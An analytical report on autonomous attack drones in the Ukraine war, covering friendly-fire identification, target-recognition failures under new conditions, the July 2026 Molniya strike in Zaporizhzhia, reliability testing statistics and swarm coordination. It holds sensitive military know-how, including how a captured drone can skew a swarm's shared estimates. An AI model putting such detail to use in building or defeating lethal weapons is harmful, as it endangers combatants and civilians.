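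Software that judges by shape alone could not distinguish a Russian M113 from a Ukrainian one. If its makers labelled the M113 as Ukrainian, the drone would let the Russian ones pass, and if they labelled it as a target, the drone would also attack those that Ukraine still uses.

Vehicles of Soviet design cause the same problem, because both sides use them. Khomenko reports in *Ukrainian Forces Destroy Russian-Captured American M113 Armored Vehicle in Combat Near Kotlyne* that in another attack, near Kotlyne, Russian troops used a captured M113 alongside their own BTR-82A, a carrier descended from Soviet models. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine outfoxes Russia near Donetsk’s fortress belt with Soviet BTR-60s* that Ukraine sent old Soviet BTR-60 carriers, rebuilt as unmanned bombs, into an assault near Lyman in September 2026. A Ukrainian drone that hunted for eight-wheeled Soviet carriers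 could have attacked the BTR-60s. Uniforms are no more reliable. A Russian soldier quoted by Lenta.ru in August said that his group had put on captured Ukrainian uniforms to get into a position and kill five men.

The last column of the table is therefore the realistic one for vehicles that both sides use. The 5 percent in the worked example is plausible only for equipment unique to one side, or for software that can use context as the Ukrainian crews did.

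### Ukraine's losses to its own side

People on the ground in Ukraine have the opposite problem of deciding whether a drone overhead is theirs, and they often get it wrong even with radios and a shared map. Serhii Beskrestnov, quoted in 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*, says that interceptor crews have very little time and do not know every type of drone. Some don't fire at unfamiliar aircraft because they fear destroying an expensive one that belongs to Ukrainian intelligence, so they may let Russian drones go.

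In 2023, the Ukrainian non-profit Aerorozvidka and the software company Cossack Labs launched UA DroneID, an identification friend or foe (IFF) system for drones. In a diagram published by Cossack Labs, an interrogator queries the drone, which replies with its tag. The drone also reports its position through its ground station, so that it appears on Delta and other military maps.

Odessa Journal's *'Aerorozvidka' and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe* reports that before the system was introduced, friendly fire accounted for "up to 50%" of downed drones. This is a maximum, and it is a share of the drones downed, not of all Ukrainian drones. If a force launches 1,000 drones and loses 100 to fire and jamming from both sides, 50 percent of the downed drones is 50 drones, or 5 percent of the launches. Other reports add little support, because both the Odessa Journal and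 dev.ua took the figure from the same account of a 2025 exhibition where the system was shown.

The 50 percent also includes drones lost to Ukrainian jamming, which often involves no mistake about identity. Baker explains in Business Insider that Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drone and Russia's Zala share frequencies, so a crew that jams one may bring down the other. The share of drones lost because someone misidentified them must therefore be lower than 50 percent.

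Aerorozvidka says that friendly fire fell by about 90 percent after the rollout. If friendly fire had caused 50 of every 100 losses and enemy action still caused the other 50, friendly fire would now account for five of 55 losses, or 9 percent. The claim comes from a developer, and it is unclear whether it accounts for changes in the number of flights. But a large improvement is plausible, since units had previously coordinated their flights in chat groups.

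Russia has similar trouble. A Ukrainian military spokesman, citing intercepted messages, said that Russian troops shoot down one in six of their own drones, according to Censor.NET's *Fiber-optic cable breaks, manufacturing defects, and "friendly fire"*. The figure is one army's claim about its enemy. A likely reason for the friendly fire, given in UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, is that commanders often do not tell anti-drone crews where friendly drones will fly.

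UA DroneID would do little to protect Ukrainian soldiers from a Ukrainian drone that chooses its own targets. Its main purpose, according to Cossack Labs' *What is UA DroneID?*, is to protect drones from friendly jamming and air defences. It also works on some ground robots, so engineers could in principle put tags on crewed vehicles and interrogators on attack drones. But the drone would have to use its radio close to the front, where jamming is heaviest, and would still have to decide what to do about a vehicle that did not answer.

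### Keeping friends out of the area

If a weapon cannot recognise friends, its users can try to keep it away from them. They give it an area and a time limit, and tell their own forces to stay out until the time is up. In the formula, this brings f close to zero, so the quality of the software hardly matters for friendly fire. The drones tested near Bakhmut in 2024 were instructed to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal, so only the choice of area protected Ukrainian soldiers.

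Separation works only if everyone follows the same plan. The Tornado in 2003 was flying at the published speed and height for a return to base, but whoever wrote those procedures had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The safe return corridors that the Defense Science Board wanted would have had the same weakness if the battery crews did not know where the corridors were.

The method suits a static front, but parts of the Ukrainian front were moving quickly in the autumn of 2026. In October Ukraine retook three villages in the Oleksandrivka sector, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Retakes Three Villages*. The same month, Militarnyi reported that Ukraine's 3rd Corps had twice sent armoured vehicles to attack behind Russian lines (*Ukraine’s 3rd Corps Advances 5 km Behind Russian Lines in Operation Vivaldi*, 2026). Drones dominate a zone that used to reach about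 15 km from the front and is still widening, according to the broadcaster Suspilne. Ukrainian armour that has advanced 5 km is therefore well inside the zone where Ukrainian drones look for Russian vehicles.

At 5 metres per second, armour covers those 5 km in about 17 minutes. If a crew launches a searching drone with a one-hour timer as the assault begins, the drone could still be searching for targets for 43 minutes after the armour arrives. The commander can hold the armour back until the drone expires, but that gives the enemy an hour to recover. A ten-minute timer makes the delay tolerable, but the area would still need a margin for navigation error, which in the earlier example reached 1.8 km after ten minutes without satellite navigation.

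Surprise makes coordination harder. Mukhina describes how the same corps took the village of Nove in September by drawing Russian reserves toward a feint. To keep drones that search for targets away from the real attack, the corps would have to tell every unit that launches them where its vehicles are going, and each of those units could leak the route. Vehicles that take a wrong turn, or lose radio contact before the plan changes, may enter the drones' search area without knowing it.

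Drones sent far behind the front avoid most friendly troops but fly over towns. For this reason, the Kyiv Independent thought Ukraine would not let its long-range drones select targets any time soon, although Ukraine has since begun trials in Crimea. Moving the search area away from the front therefore removes some of the risk to friendly soldiers but puts civilians at risk, except in places with few of either, such as open sea or an evacuated strip some distance behind a front that is not moving.

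### Replaying old missions

Ukraine may already have the data to measure how long an area stays free of friendly forces. Analysts could take the positions stored in Delta for a past day and mark the areas that a commander would have declared clear. They could then count how often a Ukrainian unit entered one of those areas within ten minutes, an hour or three hours. They would need separate counts for quiet sectors and for assaults such as Vivaldi. Each count would be a minimum because it would miss units that did not report their positions.

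Measuring the software's error rate requires a different test. In 2026 the defence ministry opened the Brave1 Dataroom, where companies can train and test military AI on realistic data, UNITED24 Media reports. Testers there could run the software on footage of Ukrainian vehicles, including types that Russia also uses. If it classified none of 300 vehicles as hostile, its true error rate would very likely be below 1 percent. A count of 240 would mean it was recognising vehicles without distinguishing Ukrainian ones from Russian ones.

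A partial count of friendly fire on drones may be available sooner. *Ukrainian defenders have neutralized over 260,000 enemy UAVs*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says that Delta verifies every engagement of an enemy drone. If the reviewers also record when the wreck turns out to be Ukrainian, the ministry could publish the monthly share of such cases, and outsiders could check the 90 percent claim.

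## How weapons behave in conditions they were not tested in

A test on footage of 300 vehicles measures how software performs only in the weather, season and landscape shown in that footage. A drone trained and tested on summer footage may have to search snow-covered fields for vehicles whose crews have since fitted them with netting and steel cages. Human pilots also have trouble in unfamiliar conditions, but a pilot with a link to the drone can notice that something looks odd and break off, whereas a drone without a link has to rely on its software.

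### Two meanings of "predictable"

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes two meanings of predictability that are often confused in arguments about these weapons. In the technical sense, a system is predictable if it performs a task as well as it did in testing. In the operational sense, predictability is how well people can anticipate what the system will do in a particular place. *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's press release for the study, cites "significant ambiguity" over what the word means for an intelligent system.

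A weapon can have one kind of predictability without the other. A drone that mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one, in every season and at the same rate as in tests, is technically reliable. But a commander who sends it over a town can't know which vehicle it will attack, or where, because that depends on who drives past. A drone that always loses its way in fog is unreliable, but a commander who knows about the fault can predict it and wait for a clear day.

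Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, reduce predictability to one question, "what will an AI system do?" They apply it to correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones, so by their standard a drone that surprises its commander by hitting a legitimate target has still behaved unpredictably.

In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser on defence technology, says a crew can show a drone what a warehouse looks like, then tell it to fly in a certain direction and attack the first one it sees. Even if the software never mistook another building for a warehouse, the crew could predict the strike only if they knew every warehouse along the route and what was in it.

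### Why recognition gets worse in a new place

Developers train recognition software by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels on thousands of pictures. This procedure does not make the software rely on the features a person would use. If most of the tanks in the pictures are dark shapes on pale grass, the software may match the labels as well by using that contrast as by using the turret and gun. Software that relies on the contrast may then give a lower score to a tank on wet ploughed earth, where the contrast disappears, and a high score to a dark haystack on snow. It usually has no separate way to signal that its training pictures contained no snow.

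Geography matters as well as weather. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes how vehicle-detection software trained on aerial pictures of one region fails to carry over to another, because roads, town layouts, vehicle types, lighting and camera angles differ. The paper's method for adapting the software improved accuracy by 4 to 23 percent compared with training on the original region alone. But the method needs pictures from the new region, and an army may have few recent ones from behind enemy lines.

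Researchers usually score such software by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the software finds most of the real objects and reports few that are not there. *SULAND v2* (July 2026) tested many detectors on pictures of surface landmines taken from drones and ground robots, first in conditions like those of the training pictures and then in different ones. Every detector scored lower in the different conditions. The smallest drop was 9 percent, from 0.880 to 0.799.

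Most detectors in the YOLO family, which are popular because they are fast enough for small computers, lost more. Beskrestnov says in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that Russia's new autonomous drones usually run one of these, YOLOv5. Detecting a mine on the ground differs from detecting a truck on a road, so the size of the loss may not be the same for these drones, but there is little reason to think that the Russian software avoids the problem.

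Detectors do poorly on small objects in bad weather. *LiG-DETR* (2026) tested detectors on drone pictures taken in sun, dusk, fog, darkness and rain that the software had not trained on. The best detector overall scored 29.1 percent, with 57.1 percent on large objects and 16.5 percent on small ones. The tank in the earlier example, eight pixels long when seen from a drone 500 metres away, counts as small by the usual convention. Detectors also do badly on tiny objects in familiar weather, so the weather accounts for only part of these low scores.

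A detector sometimes loses almost all of its performance on images from a source it was not trained on. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) trained copies of one detector on different collections of thermal images of flying drones, then tested each copy on the other collections. On the hardest collection, the copy trained on it scored 0.418, while copies trained on other collections averaged 0.027. One likely reason is that the hardest collection showed heat in false colours and others used shades of grey. The detector lost very little performance between two other collections. It also stopped detecting some targets when the camera automatically adjusted its contrast, a change that a person watching the screen might barely notice.

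These results make it hard to predict how a weapon will perform somewhere new, because developers often can't tell in advance whether a change in conditions will barely affect the software or ruin its performance. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) attributes this to the standard test collections, in which several conditions change together. A detector might do worse in one country because of the light, the roofs or the season, and the tests can't separate these causes.

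A single score also hides the distinction that matters most for a weapon. Accuracy can fall because the software overlooks tanks, which wastes drones, or because it reports buses as tanks, which kills people. Even military tests can miss this distinction. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available software on a new set of military pictures, but merged cars, buses, trucks and tanks into one "vehicle" class. This is a reasonable way to test whether the software notices vehicles, but it can't show whether the software would attack the right ones.

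Developers can fill gaps in their training pictures with simulated rain, snow and fog. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a paper on software for detecting drones, says that real pictures of bad weather are expensive to collect and label, and that such weather can't be produced on demand. Earlier work that it cites found that simulated pictures helped most when combined with a small number of real ones. Training on more simulated pictures won't make up for anything the simulation omits. UNIDIR (2023) accepts that simulated data can substitute for real pictures but warns of significant risks.

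### The strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026

The Molniya is a cheap, simple-looking Russian attack drone with fixed wings. On 6 July 2026, about six of them flew toward Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 km from the front. None was transmitting. Operators had sent one toward a petrol station. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which draws on the New York Times investigation, that drone failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

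Ukrainian investigators found no antennas in the wreckage of this and other Molniyas that had struck the city. The drones carried video cameras and a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's contents were not encrypted, and officials told Kramer they could read the terrain images that kept the drone on its route, and code showing that its makers had trained it to recognise and attack objects such as propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described it as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

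The investigators' conclusions do not all rest on equally good evidence:

| Conclusion | Basis | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Such drones carry a Jetson Orin | Wreckage from several attacks | Nvidia confirmed photographs of the computers from two recovered drones |
| Nobody was steering | No antennas and no radio signals | Officials' statements |
| The software could find propane tanks | Code on the computer | Officials' description of the code |
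| The drone was heading for a propane tank | Its destination and its training | Nothing; investigators call this most likely |

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. The Insider mentions the computers only in the wreckage of other drones, while DroneXL includes the wreckage of 6 July.

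DroneXL concedes that a missing antenna would not prove much, because a drone can fly to preset coordinates with an old-fashioned autopilot. It argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson, but a drone flying to a fixed point also needs a computer if it finds its way by comparing the ground with stored pictures. The best evidence that the drone could choose its own target is therefore the code, which the public accounts describe but do not reproduce. The investigators are probably right, since several of them examined the computer and their account fits what Beskrestnov had reported three days before the strike, but they belong to one side in the war.

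Nobody has published a cause for the collision. The drone may have misjudged its position. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, which covers the related V2U, matching the camera view to stored terrain can be inaccurate at the low heights where small drones fly. Alternatively, the drone may have had no way to detect a wall in its path. Piloted drones hit walls too, so the collision alone doesn't show that software flies worse than people.

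People chose a petrol station as the destination and trained the software to look for propane tanks, so the attack on the station was not a software failure. Regina Kharchenko, the city's acting mayor, counted 54 Russian drone hits on petrol stations there in the 24 days to 27 July, according to a CNN report cited by DroneXL. If the software had worked perfectly, the drone would have hit a propane tank in an inhabited city and might have killed more people. A pilot with a link might have steered round the building, but under the same orders would then have gone on to the petrol station.

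The strike is therefore good evidence for only part of the case against unpredictable weapons. It shows that a failure in flight can kill people nobody had aimed at. It is not an example of software mistaking a civilian object for a military one, and a ban on unpredictable weapons would not have protected the petrol station from a more reliable drone.

### What 300 trials without a failure prove

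Testing might have revealed that the drone could hit a building. But even a long run of successful tests allows more failures than most people would expect. Let p be the chance of failure in one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without any failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a weapon fails 1 percent of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A tester who sees 300 successes in a row can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1 percent. In general, the upper limit after n tests without a failure is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

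A rate of 1 percent would mean 100 failures in 10,000 launches. The rule gives only an upper limit. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't show this. Beskrestnov told NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month. If that many carried the same software, a 1 percent failure rate would mean 300 failures a month. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure.

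The rule also assumes that real launches resemble the trials. Suppose that the software fails once in 1,000 flights in clear weather and once in ten in fog, and that the army tests it only in clear weather. The software has a 74 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a quarter of the next 10,000 launches take place in fog, about 258 will fail, 250 of them in fog. The total is more than twice the limit that the trials seemed to guarantee.

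Testing every combination of conditions separately would take a very large number of trials. Four seasons, three kinds of weather, day and night, and four kinds of terrain make 96 combinations. At 300 trials each, the army needs 28,800 trials to show that the failure rate is below about 1 percent in all of them. It can test recognition cheaply by running the software on recorded pictures, but this doesn't show whether the drone would hit a wall in flight. The enemy can also add conditions that no tester thought of, such as printed patterns designed to fool the software.

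Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) conclude in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that testing cannot necessarily cover every problem a complex system might meet in a complex environment. They think limited autonomy could still be workable and lawful for particular tasks in particular conditions.

An army can follow that advice by launching only in conditions it has tested. This is easiest with terminal autonomy, because the pilot sees the weather and terrain just before locking onto the target, and little can change in the 20 seconds that follow. It is harder with a drone that searches for hours, which may start in sunshine over farmland and end in fog over a suburb.

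### One flaw in every copy

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argues that to control an autonomous system, people must be able to predict what it will do and correct it if the prediction is wrong. A person who approves each attack can stop a faulty weapon after one mistake. Without that person, the weapon can keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Every other weapon with the same software has the same fault, so large numbers could fail together before anyone steps in. Scharre thinks an army could suffer "mass fratricide", in which many of its weapons attack its own forces.

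An attack drone that carries one charge can make only one such mistake. The repetition comes from launching more drones. A rough estimate of the damage is

mistaken strikes = launches per day × share that go wrong × days until the fix

If an army launches 1,000 drones a day and a flaw sends 2 percent of them to the wrong target, the flaw causes 20 mistaken strikes a day. The total reaches 20 if the army fixes the flaw in a day and 600 if it takes a month.

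Defenders of these weapons reply that one quick update can correct the whole fleet, as it can when a decoy fools the software. Russia seems to be working this way. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, says that the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes in order to correct them. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how Russia experiments rapidly and mass-produces a drone only after it has worked in battle.

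The reply is correct but incomplete, because the makers can't start correcting a flaw until someone notices it. A correction also changes the software, so the 300 trials of the old version are only weak evidence about the new one. When an army tests weapons in battle, the early versions put the people under the flight path at risk.

Pilots are unpredictable too, because they get tired and two of them may judge the same blurred shape differently. Software gives the same answer every time it receives the same picture, so it may well be more predictable than a pilot in conditions its makers have tested thoroughly. Scharre accepts that people make errors and commit atrocities, and that automation may outperform them in normal conditions, but he objects that software can't depart from its instructions when the situation is new.

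As with decoys, pilots' mistakes would also be more spread out, while a software flaw that appears only in fog would produce a great many on the first foggy morning. Scharre's argument is therefore strongest for a large fleet that runs one program in changeable conditions. It matters much less for a few dozen drones used against one kind of target in clear weather. (Drones that react to one another can also fail in ways that tests of a single drone would miss.)

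### What comes back from a drone without a link

How quickly the makers can correct a fault depends on what they can learn from each flight. If a drone without a link swerves toward the wrong object, they have no video of it and may know only where the drone was sent and that it did not return.

Some of the Molniyas that struck Zaporizhzhia did not explode, and Ukraine recovered them with their computers intact. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that by 9 July Ukraine had also shot one down, the first confirmed interception of the AI version. Ukrainian investigators may therefore know more than the Russian engineers about why these drones fail. The engineers can still learn from reconnaissance flights and news reports of the damage. A burning petrol station would be a convenient target for testing a drone that sends no video, because it is easy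 to see from a distance, but Ukrainian officials say they do not know why Russia chose such targets.

The results that do reach the makers are likely to make the software look better than it is, because hits are easier to confirm than failures. In the test near Bakhmut, later flights established what happened to perhaps three of the ten quadcopters, all of which had hit their targets. A burnt truck is easy to find from the air, but a drone that crashed in a wood or attacked something no one thought to look for is hard to find.

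Part of this loss is avoidable. In its last seconds, a drone could send a short message giving its position, the class of object it had recognised and its score. The crew could receive the message without transmitting, so receiving it would not reveal their position. A jammer on the target would be too far from the crew's receiver to interfere much with the message. Hills and the radio horizon would block some messages from a low-flying drone, but the makers could use the rest to check whether the drone had attacked what they expected.

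### Forecasting failures before the flight

Tests of recognition software usually measure how often it is right, but a test of predictability must check whether its makers know how often it will be wrong. Before the trials, the makers would record their predictions of what share of targets it will miss and what share of harmless objects it will attack in each kind of weather and terrain. Independent testers would then choose conditions the makers had not seen. For instance, they could let the makers train the software only on footage from spring to autumn, then run the trials in January.

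If the makers forecast that the software would attack 2 percent of harmless vehicles in snow and testers found about 2 percent, a commander would at least know the risk and could decide not to launch. If the makers had forecast 0.1 percent, the same result would be more worrying than the 2 percent alone, because it would show that they did not understand their own weapon. Consistently accurate forecasts for several conditions that really were new would be strong evidence against a general ban, while repeated bad forecasts would support the ICRC's view that commanders cannot make the judgements the law requires.

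Armies could get many more trials from flights they already make. Software can run on a piloted drone without controlling it and record what it would have attacked. Reviewers can then compare its choices with the pilot's and with what was there. After 30,000 recordings without a mistaken choice, the rule of three would put the error rate below one in 10,000 for the conditions in which the pilots flew. A fibre-optic drone allows a harder test that covers flying as well as recognition, because the software can steer while the cable returns the video and a pilot stands ready to take over.

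Each launch also needs a record of the software version, the list of targets and the score required for an attack. Without this record, nobody can tell whether repeated mistakes have the same cause.

In the Zaporizhzhia case, Ukraine could publish the target list and terrain images from the drone's computer, along with any flight log that survived. If the log shows that the software gave a propane tank a high score before the collision, the drone had selected its target. If the software was still comparing the ground with its stored images, the drone hit the wall while navigating, and the case is evidence more about navigation without satellites than about target selection.

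## Whether groups of drones can be predicted

About six Molniya drones flew toward Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. If each followed its own program, investigators can explain what a drone did by examining its computer and the conditions it met. If the drones were reacting to one another, investigators would also have to work out what the others were doing, and testing one drone alone would have revealed little about how the group would behave.

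A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate by exchanging data or sensing one another, though news reports use the word for almost any large drone attack. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls a hundred drones on preset routes a large salvo rather than a swarm. It adds that drones can follow a synchronised plan without communicating, which may look like a swarm from the ground. None of the Molniyas was transmitting, so any coordination among them did not use radio.

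The drones in a salvo act independently, so the group's behaviour can be estimated from that of one drone. If one drone in 100 goes astray, about three in a salvo of 300 will. In a swarm, one drone's mistake can change what the others do.

### Ten drones and ten vehicles

Suppose that ten drones attack ten vehicles, every drone arrives, and one hit destroys a vehicle. The drones cannot communicate, so each picks a vehicle at random. The chance that all ten pick other vehicles and leave a particular one alone is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so on average 3.5 vehicles survive. About 2.6 vehicles take two or more hits, which uses up six of the ten drones. (The ten quadcopters in the "Terminator mode" test may have wasted some of their number in this way.)

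If the drones can share their choices of vehicle, each takes a different one and no vehicles survive. If jamming splits the drones into two groups of five that cannot communicate with each other, each group still picks five different vehicles, but may pick some of the same ones as the other group. If the groups pick at random, a vehicle has a one in two chance of escaping each group and a one in four chance of escaping both, so 2.5 vehicles survive on average and most of the benefit of coordination is lost.

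The result is worse if every drone ranks the vehicles the same way, for instance by size, because both groups then choose the same five.

| Which drones can hear one another | Vehicles left, random choice | Vehicles left, same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups of five | 2.5 | 5 |
| Five pairs | 3.3 | 8 |
| None | 3.5 | 9 |

Repeated hits on the same target waste drones and can also kill bystanders. A drone that strikes a minute after the first one may hit people who have come to help the wounded.

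A crew can keep drones that can't communicate from attacking the same vehicle by assigning each drone a different one before launch. This works if the vehicles are still there when the drones arrive. If three drones crash on the way, three vehicles survive whether or not the drones can communicate, but drones that can communicate can make sure those three are the least important.

### Leaders, local rules, auctions and shared maps

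The simplest way to coordinate drones is to put one in charge. In a US test at Camp Blanding, Florida, in January 2026, one drone guided three others toward a column of inflatable tanks, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). If jamming cuts off the leader, the followers can carry out their last instruction, stop, or choose a new leader. Choosing a new leader is risky when the old one is still flying, because the two may send drones to the same target.

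A group can also do without a leader if each drone follows local rules, such as keeping a certain distance from its nearest neighbours and matching their direction. Drones that watch their neighbours by camera can keep following these rules under jamming, though not in thick fog. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that Russian attack drones with distinct wing markings were seen flying in a group of six, possibly to test coordination. The markings might let the drones recognise one another by sight. If drones get their neighbours' positions by radio instead, each flies as if alone once jamming cuts the connection.

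In an auction, each drone bids for the targets and the best bid wins. Suppose drone A is 1 km from a truck and 2 km from a gun, while drone B is 1.2 km from the truck and 4 km from the gun. If each attacks the nearest target, both hit the truck. In a simple auction, A wins the truck because it is closer, and B gets the gun. That prevents duplication, but swapping the targets would cut the total distance from 5 km to 3.2 km. Under jamming, each isolated group holds its own auction for all the targets. The drones must also decide whether to reopen the bidding when a winner goes silent. If they do and the winner was only out of contact, two drones attack the same target. If they don't and the winner has crashed, no drone attacks it.

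Drones with a shared map add whatever they detect to it, and each runs the same calculation on the result. They need no auction, because identical maps give identical answers. Jamming makes the maps diverge, so the answers diverge too. Sharing everything also takes a lot of radio capacity. If each drone updates every other one separately, three drones send six messages per round and 25 drones send 600. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, drones running software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network.

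Drones in a group will usually lose contact with the operator before they lose contact with one another. In the earlier example, a drone lost its operator's 1-watt signal 4.8 km from a vehicle carrying a 10-watt jammer. By the same formula, drones flying 500 metres apart with 1-watt radios can receive one another's signals until they are about 380 metres from the jammer, because those signals travel a much shorter distance. The drones take nearly three minutes to fly between those two points, and during that time they can coordinate an attack that no person can abort.

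The drones could use the same short hops to relay the operator's commands. Nine relay drones about 1 km apart would carry the link to within roughly 800 metres of the vehicle. This would restore much of the ability to abort, but it would take nine drones to keep one attacker under control.

### Formations that no rule describes

Emergent behaviour is a pattern in a group that does not appear in the rules its members follow. *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups* (2002), by the biologist Iain Couzin and colleagues, describes a well-known example from a simulation. Each simulated animal moved away from any neighbour that was too close. If none was, it turned to match the direction of neighbours at a middle distance and moved toward those farther away.

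As the researchers widened the zone in which animals matched direction, a disordered cluster became a ring circling an empty centre, and then a group travelling one way. The rules did not include any instruction to circle. Even with the same rules and settings, the group's formation could depend on its previous formation, so knowing the rules and settings would not have been enough to predict it.

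Designers of drone flocks use rules similar to the ones these animals followed. Simulating a flock can reveal patterns such as the rings, which appeared as soon as someone ran the experiment.

A targeting rule can cause similar trouble. Suppose that each drone heads for whichever of two targets has fewer attackers. Six drones are heading for target A and four for target B. All ten read the same map at the same moment, so the six heading for A switch to B. At the next update A has no attackers, so all ten switch to A. The rule works in a test where one drone adjusts to nine others that hold their course, and fails only when all ten use it together. Letting only one drone switch per update fixes the problem, but the drones then need a way to agree on which one switches.

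### How one error spreads

Sharing detections can multiply recognition errors or remove them, depending on the rule for attacking. Suppose ten drones all look at the same 200 civilian vehicles, using the software that mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. The group could attack a vehicle if any drone reports it as military, or only if at least two do. The table gives the chance, under each rule, that the group attacks at least one civilian vehicle.

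| Reports needed | Drones err independently | All drones make the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 18% |
| Two | 0.9% | 18% |

The second report helps only if it is independent of the first. Ten drones that run the same program and view a vehicle from similar angles will be close to the case in the right-hand column, where a second report adds nothing. Drones that approach from different sides or carry different sensors would do better. A shared error can also do more harm than an error by a single drone, because several drones may attack the same bus.

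The two-report rule requires the drones to communicate with each other. A drone that has lost contact with the others cannot get a second report, so its makers must decide in advance whether it holds fire or attacks on its own evidence. If it holds fire, the enemy can stop the attack by jamming. If all ten attack on their own evidence, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle returns to 86 percent when their errors are independent.

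An enemy could also take control of one member. Suppose that ten drones estimate a target's position and, once a second, replace their estimates with the group's average. The enemy's drone ignores the average and keeps reporting a point 1 km too far east. After k rounds, the other nine are off by

1 km × (1 − 0.9ᵏ)

This shifts the group by more than 500 metres after seven seconds and about 900 metres after 22. A drone that started with the same error but accepted the average would shift the group by only 100 metres. The larger shift comes from the drone repeating its original value, which the other drones cannot distinguish from high confidence in that value unless their makers planned for it.

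One defence is to discard the highest and lowest reports in every round. This stops a single false member but not two that report the same false position, because the drones discard only one of them. Jamming gives a false member more influence if the drones use plain averages. In an isolated group of three, the false member pulls the other two more than halfway to the false position in two seconds. Encryption keeps outsiders from joining the network but is less useful against a captured drone that still holds valid keys.

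Bad information from before launch can spread in the same way. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, warn that there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence once communications begin to fail, and that autonomy "can accelerate the consequences". They help develop Swarmer's systems and cite its partnership with an intelligence company as an example of how to address the problem, so the warning also serves their commercial interest.

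### Swarms in use by 2026

Ukraine has the most combat experience with swarms, but the groups are small. The Wall Street Journal's September 2025 report describes a common mission in which a reconnaissance drone and two bombers attack a trench. An operator sets the search zone and gives the command to engage when the drones find the position. The drones then decide which one bombs first and when. One officer usually flew three drones this way, others had flown as many as eight, and Swarmer had tested 25. Three people could run a mission that would otherwise take nine.

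Nearly a year later, Militarnyi gave the same three numbers and judged that neither side had achieved swarm warfare at scale. Fink and Westlake write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many involved drones coordinating. They also write that an operator confirms the target and makes the final decision. In the trench mission, however, the command to engage seems to come before the drones find anything. If so, the operator has approved a zone and a type of position but not a particular target.

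The newest Ukrainian system carries cargo. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes software that plans routes for a group of drones so that they do not collide. The operator can switch between drones and flies each one manually in the final minutes. The system depends on secure communications, so it is evidence about saving labour rather than about operating without a link.

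Russia launches far more drones together but coordinates them less. Militarnyi found no public evidence that Shaheds share out targets in flight or reorganise after losses. Some Russian decoys may relay communications, which would be a step toward a swarm.

China has shown the largest groups, though only in demonstrations. In January 2026, state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) in *PLA Watch*. Software reportedly assigns tasks and switches drones between reconnaissance, diversion and strike. According to DroneXL (2026), a researcher involved said the drones could plan their own paths when jammed. If the software failed, one soldier could hardly control 200 drones by hand.

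EurAsian Times (2026) reports that in March China demonstrated Atlas, a truck-launched system in which one command vehicle controls up to 96 drones. In CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), an engineer says the swarm has autonomously identified a command vehicle as its target and will strike it autonomously. It is unclear whether anyone had to approve the strike.

Engineers at CETC, the state company behind the 96-drone system, also claim that the drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). This could mean that they work without an operator, without satellite navigation, or without contact with one another. Working without contact with one another would require either a plan made before launch or drones that watch one another.

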